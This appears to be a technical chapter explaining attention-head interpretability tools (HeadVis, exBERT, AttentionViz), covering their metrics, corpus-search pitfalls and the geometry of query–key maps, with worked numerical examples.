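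HeadVis colours each token in a passage by the largest attention weight it gives as a query, and a keypress switches the colouring to the largest weight it receives. Hovering over a token shows where it attends. Luger and colleagues suggest guessing where a token will attend before checking, as a quick, informal test of whether one understands the head.

The tool also lists the query and key tokens with the highest average attention. For one mid-layer head, both lists consisted mostly of place names, with some people and sports teams. The lists showed the head's general subject, but finding the rule connecting the places took much more work.

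### Storage, files and the server

On a passage of 512 tokens, each head produces 512 × 512 = 262,144 attention weights, so a model with 144 heads produces 37.7 million. At four bytes each, these weights take up about 151 megabytes, and the weights for 10,000 such passages would take up 1.5 terabytes.

Luger and colleagues therefore recommend storing only the largest weights for each query, or only those above a threshold. Keeping the top ten leaves 512 × 10 × 144 = 737,280 weights, about a fiftieth of the total. Each weight also needs an index to record its place in the matrix, calculated as the query's position times the passage length, plus the key's position. For example, the weight from position 300 to position 12 has the index 300 × 512 + 12 = 153,612. Storing these indices doubles the number of values, so the overall reduction is about 26-fold. The reduction is smaller for a left-to-right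 model, because nearly half of its original weights are zeros that don't need to be stored anyway.

If a head concentrates on a few tokens, the top ten weights contain almost all of its attention. But if a head attended evenly to 512 tokens, they would contain only 2 percent, and the display would show ten arbitrary, faint links. Entropy depends on all the weights, so the script has to calculate it before discarding any.

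The script writes its results to a folder. One file contains the metrics of every head, and each head has its own file of sampled passages. Other files contain each head's vectors, reduced to a few dimensions by PCA or UMAP for plotting. The viewer reads these files directly, so anyone can put a finished survey on an ordinary website without running the model.

The viewer needs a server only to show a head's attention on a new prompt, find where that prompt falls in the vector plots, save clusters the user has marked, and break down an attention score into contributions from features. Breaking down a score also requires a sparse dictionary trained on the same model. The viewer checks for saved results first, so a survey can include a few of these breakdowns without a server.

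The open release contains the finished viewer but only outlines of the scanning script and the server. The outlines specify the format of every file in detail, but the user has to write the code that runs the model. Luger and colleagues suggest asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to fill in the outlines. Anthropic does not maintain the code.

The release lacks some of the functions that Anthropic uses internally. According to Luger and colleagues, users can't type in their own text, or select two tokens and rank all the heads by the attention between them. Ranking heads this way helps to find which earlier head supplied the information that a later head responds to. The code includes a specification for custom prompts, so users can build the text input themselves.

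### Ready-made surveys on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring the internals of AI models, already has scans of the heads in many open models. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in June that the platform had added HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Each head has its own web address, which makes it easy to cite, and the data is available to download.

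The Head Finder function lists the heads with the highest value of a chosen metric. Lin and Chanin used it to find an induction head in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba. In one passage, the species name "Glenea anticepunctata" appears several times, and in this head each piece of the name attends to the piece that followed it in earlier copies. With BertViz, they would have had to look through the model's heads one by one, on a text that happened to contain a suitable repeat.

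Neuronpedia announced updates to HeadVis in July 2026. In November, its *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page covered 5,120 heads, 64 in each of 80 layers, and could rank them by induction score, previous-token score, entropy or self-attention. Nobody will look at that many heads, so the choice of metrics largely determines which ones people study.

Some models have fewer heads to show than you would expect from their size. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.6-27B* page lists only every fourth layer, which gives 16 layers with 24 heads each. The other layers presumably use a linear form of attention, which has no softmax weights to plot.

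### What the metrics miss

The induction score counts a pair only if the two tokens are identical. Luger and colleagues found heads in Haiku 3.5 that behave similarly but match tokens by meaning or sound, such as one that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Heads that copy literally tend to be in early layers and those that match more loosely in later ones, so ranking by induction score favours early layers and can miss the later heads.

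The score also depends on the text. Suppose the current token is "the" and the passage already contains 20 copies of it, each followed by a different word. All 20 of those words count as matches, but their weights add up to at most one, so the average over these pairs cannot exceed 0.05. A head that attends only to the right word scores no higher than one that spreads its attention over all 20. Common words therefore lower every head's score. It is still reasonable to compare heads on the same corpus, but a score of 0.2 on computer code may mean something quite different from 0.2 on news articles.

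None of the metrics in the table takes the OV circuit into account, so a high induction score doesn't establish that a head copies anything.

### What top examples hide

A head's strongest examples may be unusual, so reading a dozen of them may not be enough to name a head that a metric has singled out. Luger and colleagues looked at a head that earlier research had linked to answering multiple-choice questions, and found no such questions among its top examples. These questions make up only a small part of the dataset, and the head turned out to do something more general. Another head, known for measuring the width of a line of text, also links the two halves of years and of long words.

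Deciles help with this because they include passages where the head's attention is moderate or weak, but they sort passages by a single weight. One strong link can put a passage in the top decile even if the head behaves differently in the rest of it. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss in a small sample. If a head does something in one passage out of 1,000, a random sample of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of including that passage. Sorting by maximum weight improves the odds if the rare behaviour involves strong attention and lowers them if it doesn't.

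### How the corpus shapes the conclusion

Even a careful reading of the examples can mislead if they all come from one kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that the activations of a single BERT neuron can appear to encode one simple concept when they actually encode something far more complex. Someone who uses only one corpus may therefore find a convincing concept and be wrong about what the neuron does in general.

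For example, suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two numbers, one for how much a sentence is about sport and one for how much it is about law. In a corpus of match reports, only the first number varies much, so the sentences with the highest activations are all about sport, while in a corpus of court judgments they are all about law. Both lists are accurate, but neither shows that the activation depends on both topics.

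Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to this narrowness of common corpora. Another cause is the geometry of BERT's internal space. If sentences on similar subjects lie close together there, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to have something in common, whether or not the model uses that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found the illusion for linear combinations of neurons, which is consistent with this explanation.

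They did not study attention heads, but the same problem should arise there. A head's score is a sum over many query and key components, and the head will look simpler than it is if only some of these vary in the corpus. Purely numerical results can also change with the text. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* reports that the keys that were 76 percent predictable from five other heads on general web text were often more than 85 percent predictable on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This may be because the problems resemble one another and use less of what distinguishes the heads.

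The obvious safeguard is to check any interpretation on several datasets, but for now that takes some effort with HeadVis. Lin and Chanin generated all of Neuronpedia's HeadVis data from one corpus, a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. The Pile includes web pages, scientific papers and code, so it should be less misleading than Wikipedia alone. But several of the models on the site are trained for conversation, and heads that respond mainly to chat formatting could look inactive on this text. Short passages also can't show attention over long distances, which Luger and colleagues consider understudied. Anyone who wants to see the same head on chat transcripts or long documents has to run the scan themselves.

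## Searching an annotated corpus for similar contexts

A survey with metrics gives the user a set of passages but does not describe what they have in common. exBERT, a tool from IBM Research and Harvard, partly automates that description. The user types a sentence and selects a token, and exBERT finds the tokens in a corpus with the most similar internal vectors. Every word in the corpus already has grammatical labels, so the tool can summarise the matches by counting their labels. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann describe the main version in *exBERT* (2020). Their 2019 paper differs in some details and contains extra experiments.

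### Preparing the corpus

A script splits the corpus into sentences and runs spaCy, a language-processing library, on each one. SpaCy gives every word a part of speech, such as verb, and a dependency label for its grammatical role, such as direct object. Names also get an entity type, such as person or place. If the transformer breaks a word into several pieces, each piece gets the word's labels. Special tokens like BERT's separator have no grammatical role, so Hoover and colleagues removed them from the corpus in the 2019 version.

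The script then runs the model on every sentence and stores two vectors for each token at each layer. The token embedding is the token's full vector at the layer's output. The context embedding contains only what the attention heads have gathered for that token.

In BERT-base, both vectors have 768 components. At four bytes per component, the vectors for all 12 layers take up about 74 kilobytes per token, so a book of 50,000 tokens needs about 3.7 gigabytes, and exBERT stores the attention weights as well. Hoover and colleagues warn users about this storage requirement in the documentation. They also note that corpus search works only for English, and that anyone adding a new type of model may have to alter its code to extract the separate head outputs. The attention display, which resembles BertViz's head view, works without this preparation.

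### From a selected token to 50 matches

To build the context embedding, exBERT takes the output of each head, divides it by its length and joins the results end to end:

C = (h₁/|h₁|, h₂/|h₂|, …, hₙ/|hₙ|)

Here hᵢ is the weighted sum of value vectors that head i outputs for the token, before the output matrix is applied. Each head contributes a vector of length 1.

The user chooses which heads to search by, and exBERT sets the components of all the others to zero. It then computes the cosine similarity (the dot product divided by both lengths) between the resulting vector and the context embedding of every token in the corpus, and returns the 50 most similar tokens. Since each head's part of an embedding has the same length, this ranks the corpus tokens by their average similarity over the selected heads.

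Suppose a model has two heads, each with a two-component output. For the selected token "escape", head 1 outputs (3, 4) and head 2 outputs (1, 0), which become (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) after normalisation. The corpus contains three tokens, whose normalised outputs appear below.

| Corpus token | Head 1 output | Head 2 output | Similarity in head 1 | Similarity in head 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
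| flee | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| see | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| of | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The best match is "flee" with head 1 selected, "of" with head 2, and "see" with both. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect with images, using a tool that searches by the heads of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. For a photograph of pandas, one head retrieved images with similar colours and another retrieved images of animals.

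Normalisation makes idle heads count as much as active ones in a search over all heads. A head that attends mostly to a sink tends to produce a very short output, but exBERT scales this to the same length as all the others. *Multi-Head RAG* (Besta, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024), which uses head outputs to retrieve documents for a language model, weights the heads instead. Each head's weight is the average length of its outputs multiplied by the average cosine distance between them. A head with an average length of 2 and an average distance of 0.5 gets a weight of 1, while an idle head with an average length of 0.1 and the same distance gets 0.05.

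### Similar outputs can come from different attention

The search compares what heads output rather than where they attend. If one token puts all its attention on a token with value vector (1, 1), and another splits its attention equally between tokens with value vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), both outputs are (1, 1) and the two match perfectly. Conversely, two tokens that each attend to the previous word may not match at all if those words differ.

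Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, found evidence of this in BERT. They compared head outputs within single texts of 128 tokens, using unnormalised dot products. In the last layer, nearly all the heads had similar attention maps, concentrated on full stops and commas, but their outputs grouped the tokens differently. One head linked copies of the same word across the whole text, such as "airport" at positions 1 and 109, while most others linked tokens that were closer together.

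In the 2019 version of exBERT, Hoover and colleagues selected "of" in the phrase "the din of her city" and searched the corpus for tokens where a BERT head in layer 2 produced similar output. In all 50 matches, the head attended to the next word. The matches were mostly prepositions, and the words after them were often possessives like "her" or "its". Hoover and colleagues concluded that the head had learned to attend to possessives after prepositions. A simpler explanation is that the head copies information from whatever word comes next. Its output for "of" would then mostly reflect "her", and the closest outputs in the corpus would come from tokens before similar words.

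exBERT displays two histograms. One counts the labels of the matched tokens, and the other counts the labels of the tokens they attend to most. It also prints the matched sentences, with coloured columns for the labels of the neighbouring words.

The 50 matches depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, as do the contributions in BertViz's neuron view. Stretching the value matrix in one direction and undoing the stretch in the output matrix would change the angles between the stored outputs without changing what the model computes. Comparing the outputs after applying the output matrix would avoid this problem.

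### BERT and GPT-2 need different displays

With BERT, users can replace any word with the mask token, which BERT learned to fill in during training, and see which contexts match the masked position. The histograms then count the labels of the matched tokens. GPT-2 uses the vector at each position to predict the next token, so for GPT-2 and similar models exBERT counts the labels of the word after each match. A histogram full of nouns means the matches come just before nouns.

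For both types of model, users can hide the special tokens, and exBERT then rescales the remaining attention weights to sum to one. If a head gives the separator 0.9 and two words 0.08 and 0.02, the display shows 0.8 and 0.2 for the words. Rescaling makes faint patterns visible, but it can make a head that attends almost entirely to the separator look strongly focused on one word.

### Three heads in BERT

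Hoover and colleagues tried the tool on heads that seemed to follow grammatical relations, like those Clark and colleagues had found with their dependency tests. Hoover's team numbers heads from one, so head 5-3 is the third head in layer 5.

Hoover and colleagues' main test sentence is about a girl who "ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city". With "escape" masked, head 5-3 attends from the gap to the preceding "to", which counts as an auxiliary. They searched *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* for similar outputs from this head. The matches were verbs, and most of their attention went to auxiliaries.

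Head 7-5 links prepositions and their objects. A search for "in" over part of Wikipedia returned many other sentences with this pattern.

Head 5-5 appears to resolve coreference. In a sentence about someone called Kim, both "she" and "her" attend strongly to "Kim" and only weakly to anything else. In the corpus search, the head seemed to link pronouns to names rather than to common words such as "woman" or "mother". Hoover and colleagues could not search for coreference itself; they say this is because the annotated corpus lacks parse trees.

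Coreference is hard to identify from exBERT's labels because it is a relation between two tokens, and each label describes only one. Even a parse tree might not be enough, because it connects words by grammar and often doesn't directly link a pronoun to the name it refers to. Splitting the corpus into sentences also excludes references to anything in an earlier sentence.

The same limitation affects the grammatical heads. The label on "to" marks it as an auxiliary but doesn't identify its verb. A head that attends from each verb to the nearest auxiliary, even when that auxiliary belongs to another verb, could therefore produce the same histograms as a head that always attends to the verb's own auxiliary. Clark and colleagues could distinguish these two heads in their tests because their annotations linked specific pairs of words.

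### How a masked word comes to look like a verb

Hoover and colleagues also followed the masked "escape" through BERT's layers. In layer 1, the tokens with the most similar embeddings were punctuation marks and determiners such as "the". These are the most common tokens in English, so the embedding probably contained little information about the missing word. In layer 6 the matches still weren't verbs, but by layer 9 they clearly were. When Hoover and colleagues searched by the outputs of all the heads instead of by embeddings, verbs dominated several layers earlier.

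In the 2019 version, Hoover and colleagues found the same order but a smaller gap, with the head outputs matching verbs in layer 5 and the embedding in layer 6. In the later layers, the embedding also matched some prepositions before settling on verbs. BERT's final predictions included "pass", "see" and "breathe". The 2020 experiments used the case-sensitive BERT, which may account for the difference.

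The two searches aren't quite comparable, so they don't show that the heads detect the verb before the rest of the model does. The embedding at the gap starts as the vector for the mask token, which ordinary text does not contain, and each layer adds to it. Information about verbs could already be there in layer 5 but make up too small a part of the vector to determine its nearest neighbours. Head outputs contain much less of the original vector, so the same information would stand out sooner. Training a classifier to detect verbs from the embedding would better show when the information appears.

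The 2019 version also includes a search for heads that link verbs to their direct objects. With all the heads of layer 5 selected, 18 of the 50 matches attended most to a direct object, but no single head showed this pattern. Six heads attended strongly to "din", the object of "escape", yet a search using those six mostly found objects of prepositions. A search using another pair of heads found direct objects, along with some determiners. Hoover and colleagues concluded that BERT detects direct objects in these layers by combining heads. That may be right, but 12 heads can form 4,095 selections, and a user who tries enough of them is likely to find one that fits a given label.

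### Auxiliaries, direct objects and gender in GPT-2

In GPT-2 small, Hoover and colleagues found several heads that respond to auxiliaries. Those in earlier layers confused the "to" of "to escape" with the preposition "to", which suggests that they mainly recognise the word itself. A clear auxiliary pattern emerged only in layer 8. Some confusion is to be expected, because GPT-2's vector for "to" can't contain information about the verb that follows.

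Head 5-12 attends mainly to a preceding verb and matches contexts in which the next word is a direct object. Hoover and colleagues were surprised to find this apparently complex relation in an earlier layer than the auxiliary pattern. A later finding suggests that the head may simply copy information from the previous token. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a list of GPT-2 small heads from earlier research, in which head (4, 11) does this. That list counts from zero, so (4, 11) is the same head if Hoover and colleagues count both layers and heads from one.

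A previous-token head could easily produce this result without detecting direct objects. In "escape the din", it would attend from "the" to "escape", so its output would carry information about a verb. The closest matches in the corpus would be other words that come straight after verbs, and many of those are determiners followed by a direct object.

Hoover and colleagues also used exBERT to look for gender bias. After "The man visited the nurse and told", GPT-2 gave "her" a probability of 90 percent and "him" 6 percent. With "doctor" in place of "nurse", "him" rose to 68 percent and "her" fell to 18 percent. The attention patterns in the last three layers looked much the same for both sentences, so the difference in predictions could come from the value vectors, the feed-forward layers or earlier attention.

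### Judging a histogram

If 40 of the 50 matches are verbs, whether this suggests that the head responds to verbs depends on how common verbs are in the corpus. If they make up 15 percent of the tokens, a random set of 50 would contain only seven or eight, far fewer than 40. In a list of short commands, where verbs might make up 75 percent, a random set would contain about 38.

The histogram of attended tokens needs a different baseline, because the matches may already be unusual. The shares in this table are invented to show how much the choice of baseline can matter for the 18 direct objects in the 2019 search.

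| Result | Baseline | Share in baseline | Expected among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 matches are verbs | All tokens | 15% | 7.5 |
| 18 matches attend most to a direct object | All tokens | 5% | 2.5 |
| 18 matches attend most to a direct object | Verbs only | 30% | 15 |

18 is about seven times the number expected in a random set of 50 tokens. But if the matches are nearly all verbs, they should be compared with other verbs, and random sets of 50 verbs would often contain 18 or more. The search would then have found verbs without showing any special connection to direct objects. Similarly, if a search for "to" returns 50 copies of "to", the proportion of auxiliaries should be compared with the proportion among all occurrences of "to" in the corpus.

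Repetition can make a result look stronger than it is. *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* often repeats phrases like "the Wicked Witch of the West", so 50 matches may represent only a few distinct contexts. exBERT also returns 50 matches however distant, so in a small corpus the last few may have little to do with the selected token.

Hoover and colleagues acknowledge that a few neighbours of one token may not reveal a head's global behaviour. They recommend using exBERT to narrow down hypotheses quickly, then testing the remaining ones statistically on more data. For example, one could measure how often head 5-12 attends to a verb that isn't the previous word.

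### Other ways to search

*Dodrio* (2021) starts from the heads instead of a sentence. It scores every head for semantics, syntax and importance to the model, and shows the scores through colour and size. A user can pick a head with a high syntactic score and compare its attention with the grammatical structure of a sentence. This is a better starting point for someone who wants to find a grammatical head and has no particular sentence in mind. But the scores reflect only properties that somebody chose to measure, whereas the sentences exBERT retrieves may share something that no label describes.

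Several newer methods search by attention output, so the user doesn't need to supply a sentence. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses a sparse dictionary, a learned set of directions called features, only a few of which are active at any token. It describes the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The features were most abstract in the middle layers, while those in the last layer were mainly for grammatical adjustments and common word pairs. Neuronpedia hosts one of these dictionaries, *10-ATT-KK*, which has 24,576 features for layer 10. Its inputs are the joined head outputs that exBERT would use, but the vectors keep their original lengths.

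In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), He, Wang and colleagues replaced each attention layer with thousands of smaller units. Each unit's output lies along a single direction, so its activation at a token is one number, and its strongest contexts are as simple to list as a neuron's. They scanned 100 million activations and kept the 16 strongest for each unit. Their display divides each activation into contributions from the attended tokens, calculated by multiplying attention weights by values. One unit in Pythia-160M, a small research model, does induction specifically for the word "you" and is split about equally between two of the original heads. About a quarter of the units are spread over several heads, so searching by any one of those heads would reveal only part of what such a unit does.

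*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) predicts a head's output from average behaviour and lists the contexts where the actual output differs most from the prediction. For one head, these included a passage about $1,000-a-head tickets, where the difference corresponded to words such as "whopping" and "maximum". Another was the phrase "little, if any", where it corresponded to "whatsoever". This method filters out what the head does everywhere, but it can hide important heads. In Gemma 2 2B, the heads whose outputs can transfer a task from one prompt to another were among the most predictable on general text.

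In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive directions from each head's weight matrices and automatically generate descriptions of them. They test the descriptions on contexts that strongly activate the direction and on random contexts that do not activate it, a version of the base-rate check.

Among interactive tools from 2026, HeadVis is the most similar to exBERT's search. It can place a new prompt in a plot of a head's outputs over the dataset, so the user can inspect nearby examples. Luger and colleagues compute a separate output for each pair of tokens by passing the attended token's vector through the OV circuit and multiplying the result by the attention weight. exBERT's context embedding adds up the contributions from all the attended tokens, so two unrelated links can blend into one vector. HeadVis keeps these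 links separate, but its plots show only a few dimensions, and points that look close together may be far apart in the full space.

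## Building a joint map of queries and keys

exBERT and HeadVis compare what a head outputs for different tokens. AttentionViz compares the vectors that determine where the head attends. For each head, it plots queries and keys from many inputs together, as points on one map. Since scores come from dot products of queries and keys, Yeh and colleagues expected the relative positions of the points to give clues about how the head distributes its attention. Ideally, each query would lie closest to the keys it scores highest with, and the map would show the head's matching rule at a glance.

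But a query and a key can have a large dot product and still be far apart. Much of the AttentionViz method consists of adjusting the vectors so that distances match dot products more closely, without changing the head's attention.

### From sentences to a scatterplot

For each head of BERT or GPT-2 small, the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw 200 sentences at random from a dataset and run the model on them.
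2. Record the head's query and key for every token. This gives about 10,000 vectors of 64 components, half of them queries and half keys.
3. Multiply every query by a number c and divide every key by c.
4. Add the same vector to every key, so that the average key coincides with the average query.
5. Reduce the vectors to two or three dimensions with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP, and plot the queries in green and the keys in pink.

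Yeh and colleagues describe the shift before the scaling. Cynthia Chen, a co-author, scales first in *Visualizing Attention*, a web page about this part of the project. Scaling first keeps the query and key averages together, whereas scaling after the shift would generally separate them again.

The three methods in the last step give different pictures. PCA is linear and keeps the directions in which the points vary most. The other two are designed mainly to keep near neighbours together, and can distort the larger layout.

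The method also works for vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. For ViT-32, which uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, Yeh and colleagues plotted ten images, or 1,000 points per head. ViT-16 has smaller patches, so four images were enough to give 1,576 points.

Preparing one text dataset took about three hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and preparing the images for ViT-32 took about 30 minutes. Each model has 144 heads, and plotting each head with three methods, in both two and three dimensions, gives 864 plots per model. AttentionViz loads the plots from files, which takes about six seconds for a text dataset.

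The tool opens on a grid of maps, one for each head. Clicking a map enlarges it. Clicking a point highlights the other tokens from the same sentence and opens a display like BertViz's head view. Users can colour the points by position in the sentence or by vector length. They can also draw lines from each token to the two tokens it attends to most.

### Shifting the keys

Before any adjustment, the queries and keys often form two separate clouds, which makes them hard to compare. Moving the keys onto the queries is harmless because attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. If v is any vector and kⱼ is the key of token j, then

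q·(kⱼ + v) = q·kⱼ + q·v

The extra term q·v is the same for every key, so it cancels out of the differences and the weights stay the same.

In the example from the first section, the query is (1, 1, 2, 0), and its dot products with the three keys are 4, 2 and 0. Adding v = (0, 0, 1, −2) to every key raises the dot products to 6, 4 and 2, but the weights are still 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Shifting the queries by a vector u gives

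(q + u)·kⱼ = q·kⱼ + u·kⱼ

Here the extra term depends on the key, so it generally doesn't cancel. Adding u = (0, 0, 0, 1) to the example query changes the dot products to 4, 7 and 3, and the weights to 0.16, 0.74 and 0.10. The head would then attend mainly to the second token instead of the first.

Some query shifts leave attention unchanged. Adding (5, 0, 3, 1) raises all three dot products by 8, because the keys don't differ in that direction. *ClusterAttention* (2026) concludes more generally that two queries can be arbitrarily far apart and still attend identically if the keys don't vary in some direction. Distance between two queries on a joint map is therefore weak evidence that they behave differently.

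The same asymmetry applies to the biases that some models add to their queries and keys. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) proves that a key bias has no effect on softmax attention, while a query bias does. This fits the finding that GPT-2 small produces its attention sink through the query bias.

The shift preserves the weights but changes the scores, adding q·v to every score of a query q. One query's scores for two keys can still be compared after the shift, but comparing scores between queries may be misleading because q·v varies from query to query.

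### Choosing the scale

Multiplying the queries by c and dividing the keys by c leaves every dot product unchanged, since the two factors cancel. Yeh and colleagues introduced this step because of GPT-2, where queries are on average 4.59 units shorter than keys. In BERT, queries are on average only 0.41 units longer than keys. Without scaling, the queries of a GPT-2 head might appear as a small, tight cluster surrounded by widely spread keys.

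To choose c, Chen tried seven values between 0.2 and 5 and measured how closely distance and dot product correlate for each. She considered only the nearest pairs, since readers will notice these on the map. The cut-off t is the distance that 0.5 percent of a head's query–key pairs fall below. A pair at distance s gets the weight (t − s)², so if t is 0.2, a pair at distance 0.1 counts 100 times as much as one at 0.19. The best c is the one whose weighted correlation is closest to −1, which would mean that the dot product falls linearly with distance.

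Chen also tried a simpler rule that makes the median query and the median key the same length. If their lengths are 2 and 8, the rule doubles the queries and halves the keys, making both lengths 4. She left open whether correlation is the best measure of a map's quality.

Scaling alone doesn't change cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors), because the angle doesn't depend on length. But scaling changes how far the keys then have to move to meet the queries, and that shift changes the angles.

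### When the nearest key has a lower score

Multiplying out the squared distance between a query and a key gives

|q − k|² = |q|² + |k|² − 2q·k

If all the keys had the same length, the first two terms would be constant for a given query, and the nearest key would always have the highest score. When lengths vary, a long key looks further away than its score warrants, as the three keys from the first section show.

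| Key | q·k | Squared length of key | Squared distance from q | Cosine distance from q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ = (1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.06 |
| k₂ = (0, 0, 1, 5) | 2 | 26 | 28 | 0.84 |
| k₃ = (1, −1, 0, 3) | 0 | 11 | 17 | 1.00 |

The third key is nearer to the query than the second key is, although it has a lower score. The second key is further away mainly because of its fourth component, which doesn't affect its score with this query.

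Scaling with c = 2 corrects the order here, giving squared distances of 16.75, 26.5 and 26.75. Larger values of c shrink the keys, which makes their lengths matter less, but also move the queries farther from all the keys, so the best scale is a compromise between these effects.

Cosine distance puts the keys in the right order without any scaling. Yeh and colleagues found that it generally corresponded better to the dot product than ordinary distance did, but it can still put keys in the wrong order. Tripling the length of k₂ would raise its dot product to 6, the highest of the three, but leave its cosine distance at 0.84. Cosine distance also depends on where the origin is. Subtracting 5 from the fourth component of every key changes none of this query's dot products, but it changes the cosine distance of k₂ to 0.18 and that of k₁ to 0.69.

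To check how often this matters, Yeh and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product for every head. A value of −1 would mean that a smaller distance always goes with a larger dot product. The average was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2 on sentences from Wikipedia, and −0.873 for ViT-32 and −0.884 for ViT-16 on photographs.

These correlations are strong partly because of how dot product and cosine distance are defined. The dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle, so a head whose queries all had one length and whose keys all had another would have a correlation of exactly −1. The averages also cover all pairs, so they are weak evidence about the few high-scoring pairs that determine most of the attention. Cosine distance is normally computed on the full vectors, so the figures probably don't include the distortion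 from reducing 64 dimensions to two.

### A distance that always follows the score

Recommender systems face a similar problem. Many represent each user and item as a vector and recommend the items whose vectors have the largest dot products with the user's. Fast search methods usually look for the nearest points instead. *Speeding Up the Xbox Recommender System Using a Euclidean Transformation* (Bachrach, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2014) converts the search for the largest dot products into a search for the nearest points by adding a coordinate to each vector.

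Applied to attention, the construction starts with the length R of the longest key. Each key gets an extra coordinate of √(R² − |k|²), and the query gets an extra 0. Every key then has length R, and the dot products haven't changed, because the new coordinate is multiplied by zero. The squared distance becomes

|q|² + R² − 2q·k

For a given query, the squared distance depends only on the dot product. In the example, R² is 26 and |q|² is 6, so the squared distances are 32 minus twice the dot product, or 24, 28 and 32. The keys are now in the right order, and the method works for any query and any set of keys.

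Distances from different queries are still not comparable, because |q|² varies. A second extra coordinate could fix this. It would be zero for every key, and its value for each query would be chosen to give all the queries the same length. The squared distance between any query and any key would then be a constant minus twice their dot product.

The drawback for a map is that the distances can be nearly equal. If the sample also contained a key of length 100, the squared distances in the example would be 9,998, 10,002 and 10,006. The order would still be right, but the distances would differ by less than a tenth of a percent, and a two-dimensional plot would hardly show the differences. The construction suits a search algorithm, which needs only the order, but the approximate distances in AttentionViz may be more useful for a map.

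### One head, many possible maps

Scaling is a special case of a much larger freedom. Let M be any square matrix that has an inverse. Multiplying the queries by M and the keys by the transpose of its inverse, written M⁻ᵀ, preserves every dot product:

(Mq)·(M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀk = q·k

Changing a model's query and key matrices in this way would leave its output the same on every input. Morrow notes that any biases have to change along with the matrices.

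The rotations that rearranged the contributions in BertViz's neuron view don't affect distances or angles in a joint map, because they turn queries and keys together. Stretching can change both, even when the dot products stay the same. The table gives the squared distance and the cosine distance from the query to each key in three versions of the same head. In the second version, the keys' fourth components are a tenth of their original size. The third also makes the keys' first two components ten times larger. The query's components change by the inverse factors, so the dot products are always 4, 2 and 0.

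| Key | Original | Fourth component ÷ 10 | First two components also × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 1 / 0.06 | 1 / 0.06 | 197 / 0.86 |
| k₂ | 28 / 0.84 | 3.25 / 0.27 | 1.27 / 0.11 |
| k₃ | 17 / 1.00 | 8.09 / 1.00 | 204 / 1.00 |

In the second version, k₂ is nearer than k₃, so ordinary distance is no longer misleading. In the third, k₂ is the nearest key by both measures, although k₁ has twice its dot product. A reader could draw a different conclusion from each map, even though the heads behave identically. Bachrach and colleagues' construction would keep the keys in the right order in all three.

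For a head in BERT or GPT-2 small, M has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, which we can choose almost freely. AttentionViz adjusts only the overall scale and otherwise keeps the coordinates that training produced. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) argues that no standard training algorithm treats all these equivalent versions of a model alike. The coordinates of a trained head may therefore partly reflect how it was trained, so a map's appearance doesn't depend only on what the head computes.

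One remedy would be to agree on standard coordinates. Morrow describes a way to rewrite the query and key matrices so that each consists of perpendicular directions, with the same strengths in both. This normally fixes everything except the order and signs of the directions. It would make maps reproducible, but it doesn't ensure that nearby queries and keys have high attention scores.

Another remedy is to base distances on the scores. *ClusterAttention* takes a sample of queries and defines the distance between two keys using the average squared difference between their scores. Two keys that have the same score for every sampled query are then at distance zero, however far apart they lie in the original space. If the sample contained only the example query, changing the fourth component of k₂ from 5 to 500 would not change k₂'s distance to any other key. These distances are the same for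 every choice of M because they depend only on scores.

*OpenAttention* (2026) uses the same idea to build a space in which ordinary distance between keys approximates the expected difference in their scores. It stretches the directions in which queries are large and drops those that matter little, keeping 16 dimensions. The paper uses this space to group similar keys and so speed up attention. Measuring distance there instead of between the original keys raised the benchmark score modestly, from 85.42 to 86.30. On a map, this space would give a principled layout for the keys, but it would not determine where to put the queries.

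### Neighbours that never attend to each other

The attention weight on a key also depends on the scores of the other keys, so distance would not show the weight even if it followed the score perfectly. In the example, k₁ has a score of 2 and gets 67 percent of the attention. If the only other key in the text had a score of 5, k₁ would get less than 5 percent. When a query lies far from every key, its attention weights still sum to one, and nearly all of that weight may go to the nearest key.

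Most neighbours on a map also come from different inputs, and a query can never attend to a key from another input. With 200 sentences averaging 25 tokens each, the map of one head has about 5,000 queries and 5,000 keys, which form 25 million pairs. Only about 200 × 25 × 25 = 125,000 of these pairs, or one in 200, come from the same sentence. In GPT-2, the causal mask also rules out nearly half of the pairs within a sentence.

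When a query lies next to a key from another sentence, the head would probably give the pair a high score if they occurred together. The map combines many inputs because such pairs help us find a general rule. The score is still hypothetical, because putting the two tokens into one text would change their vectors in every layer after the first.

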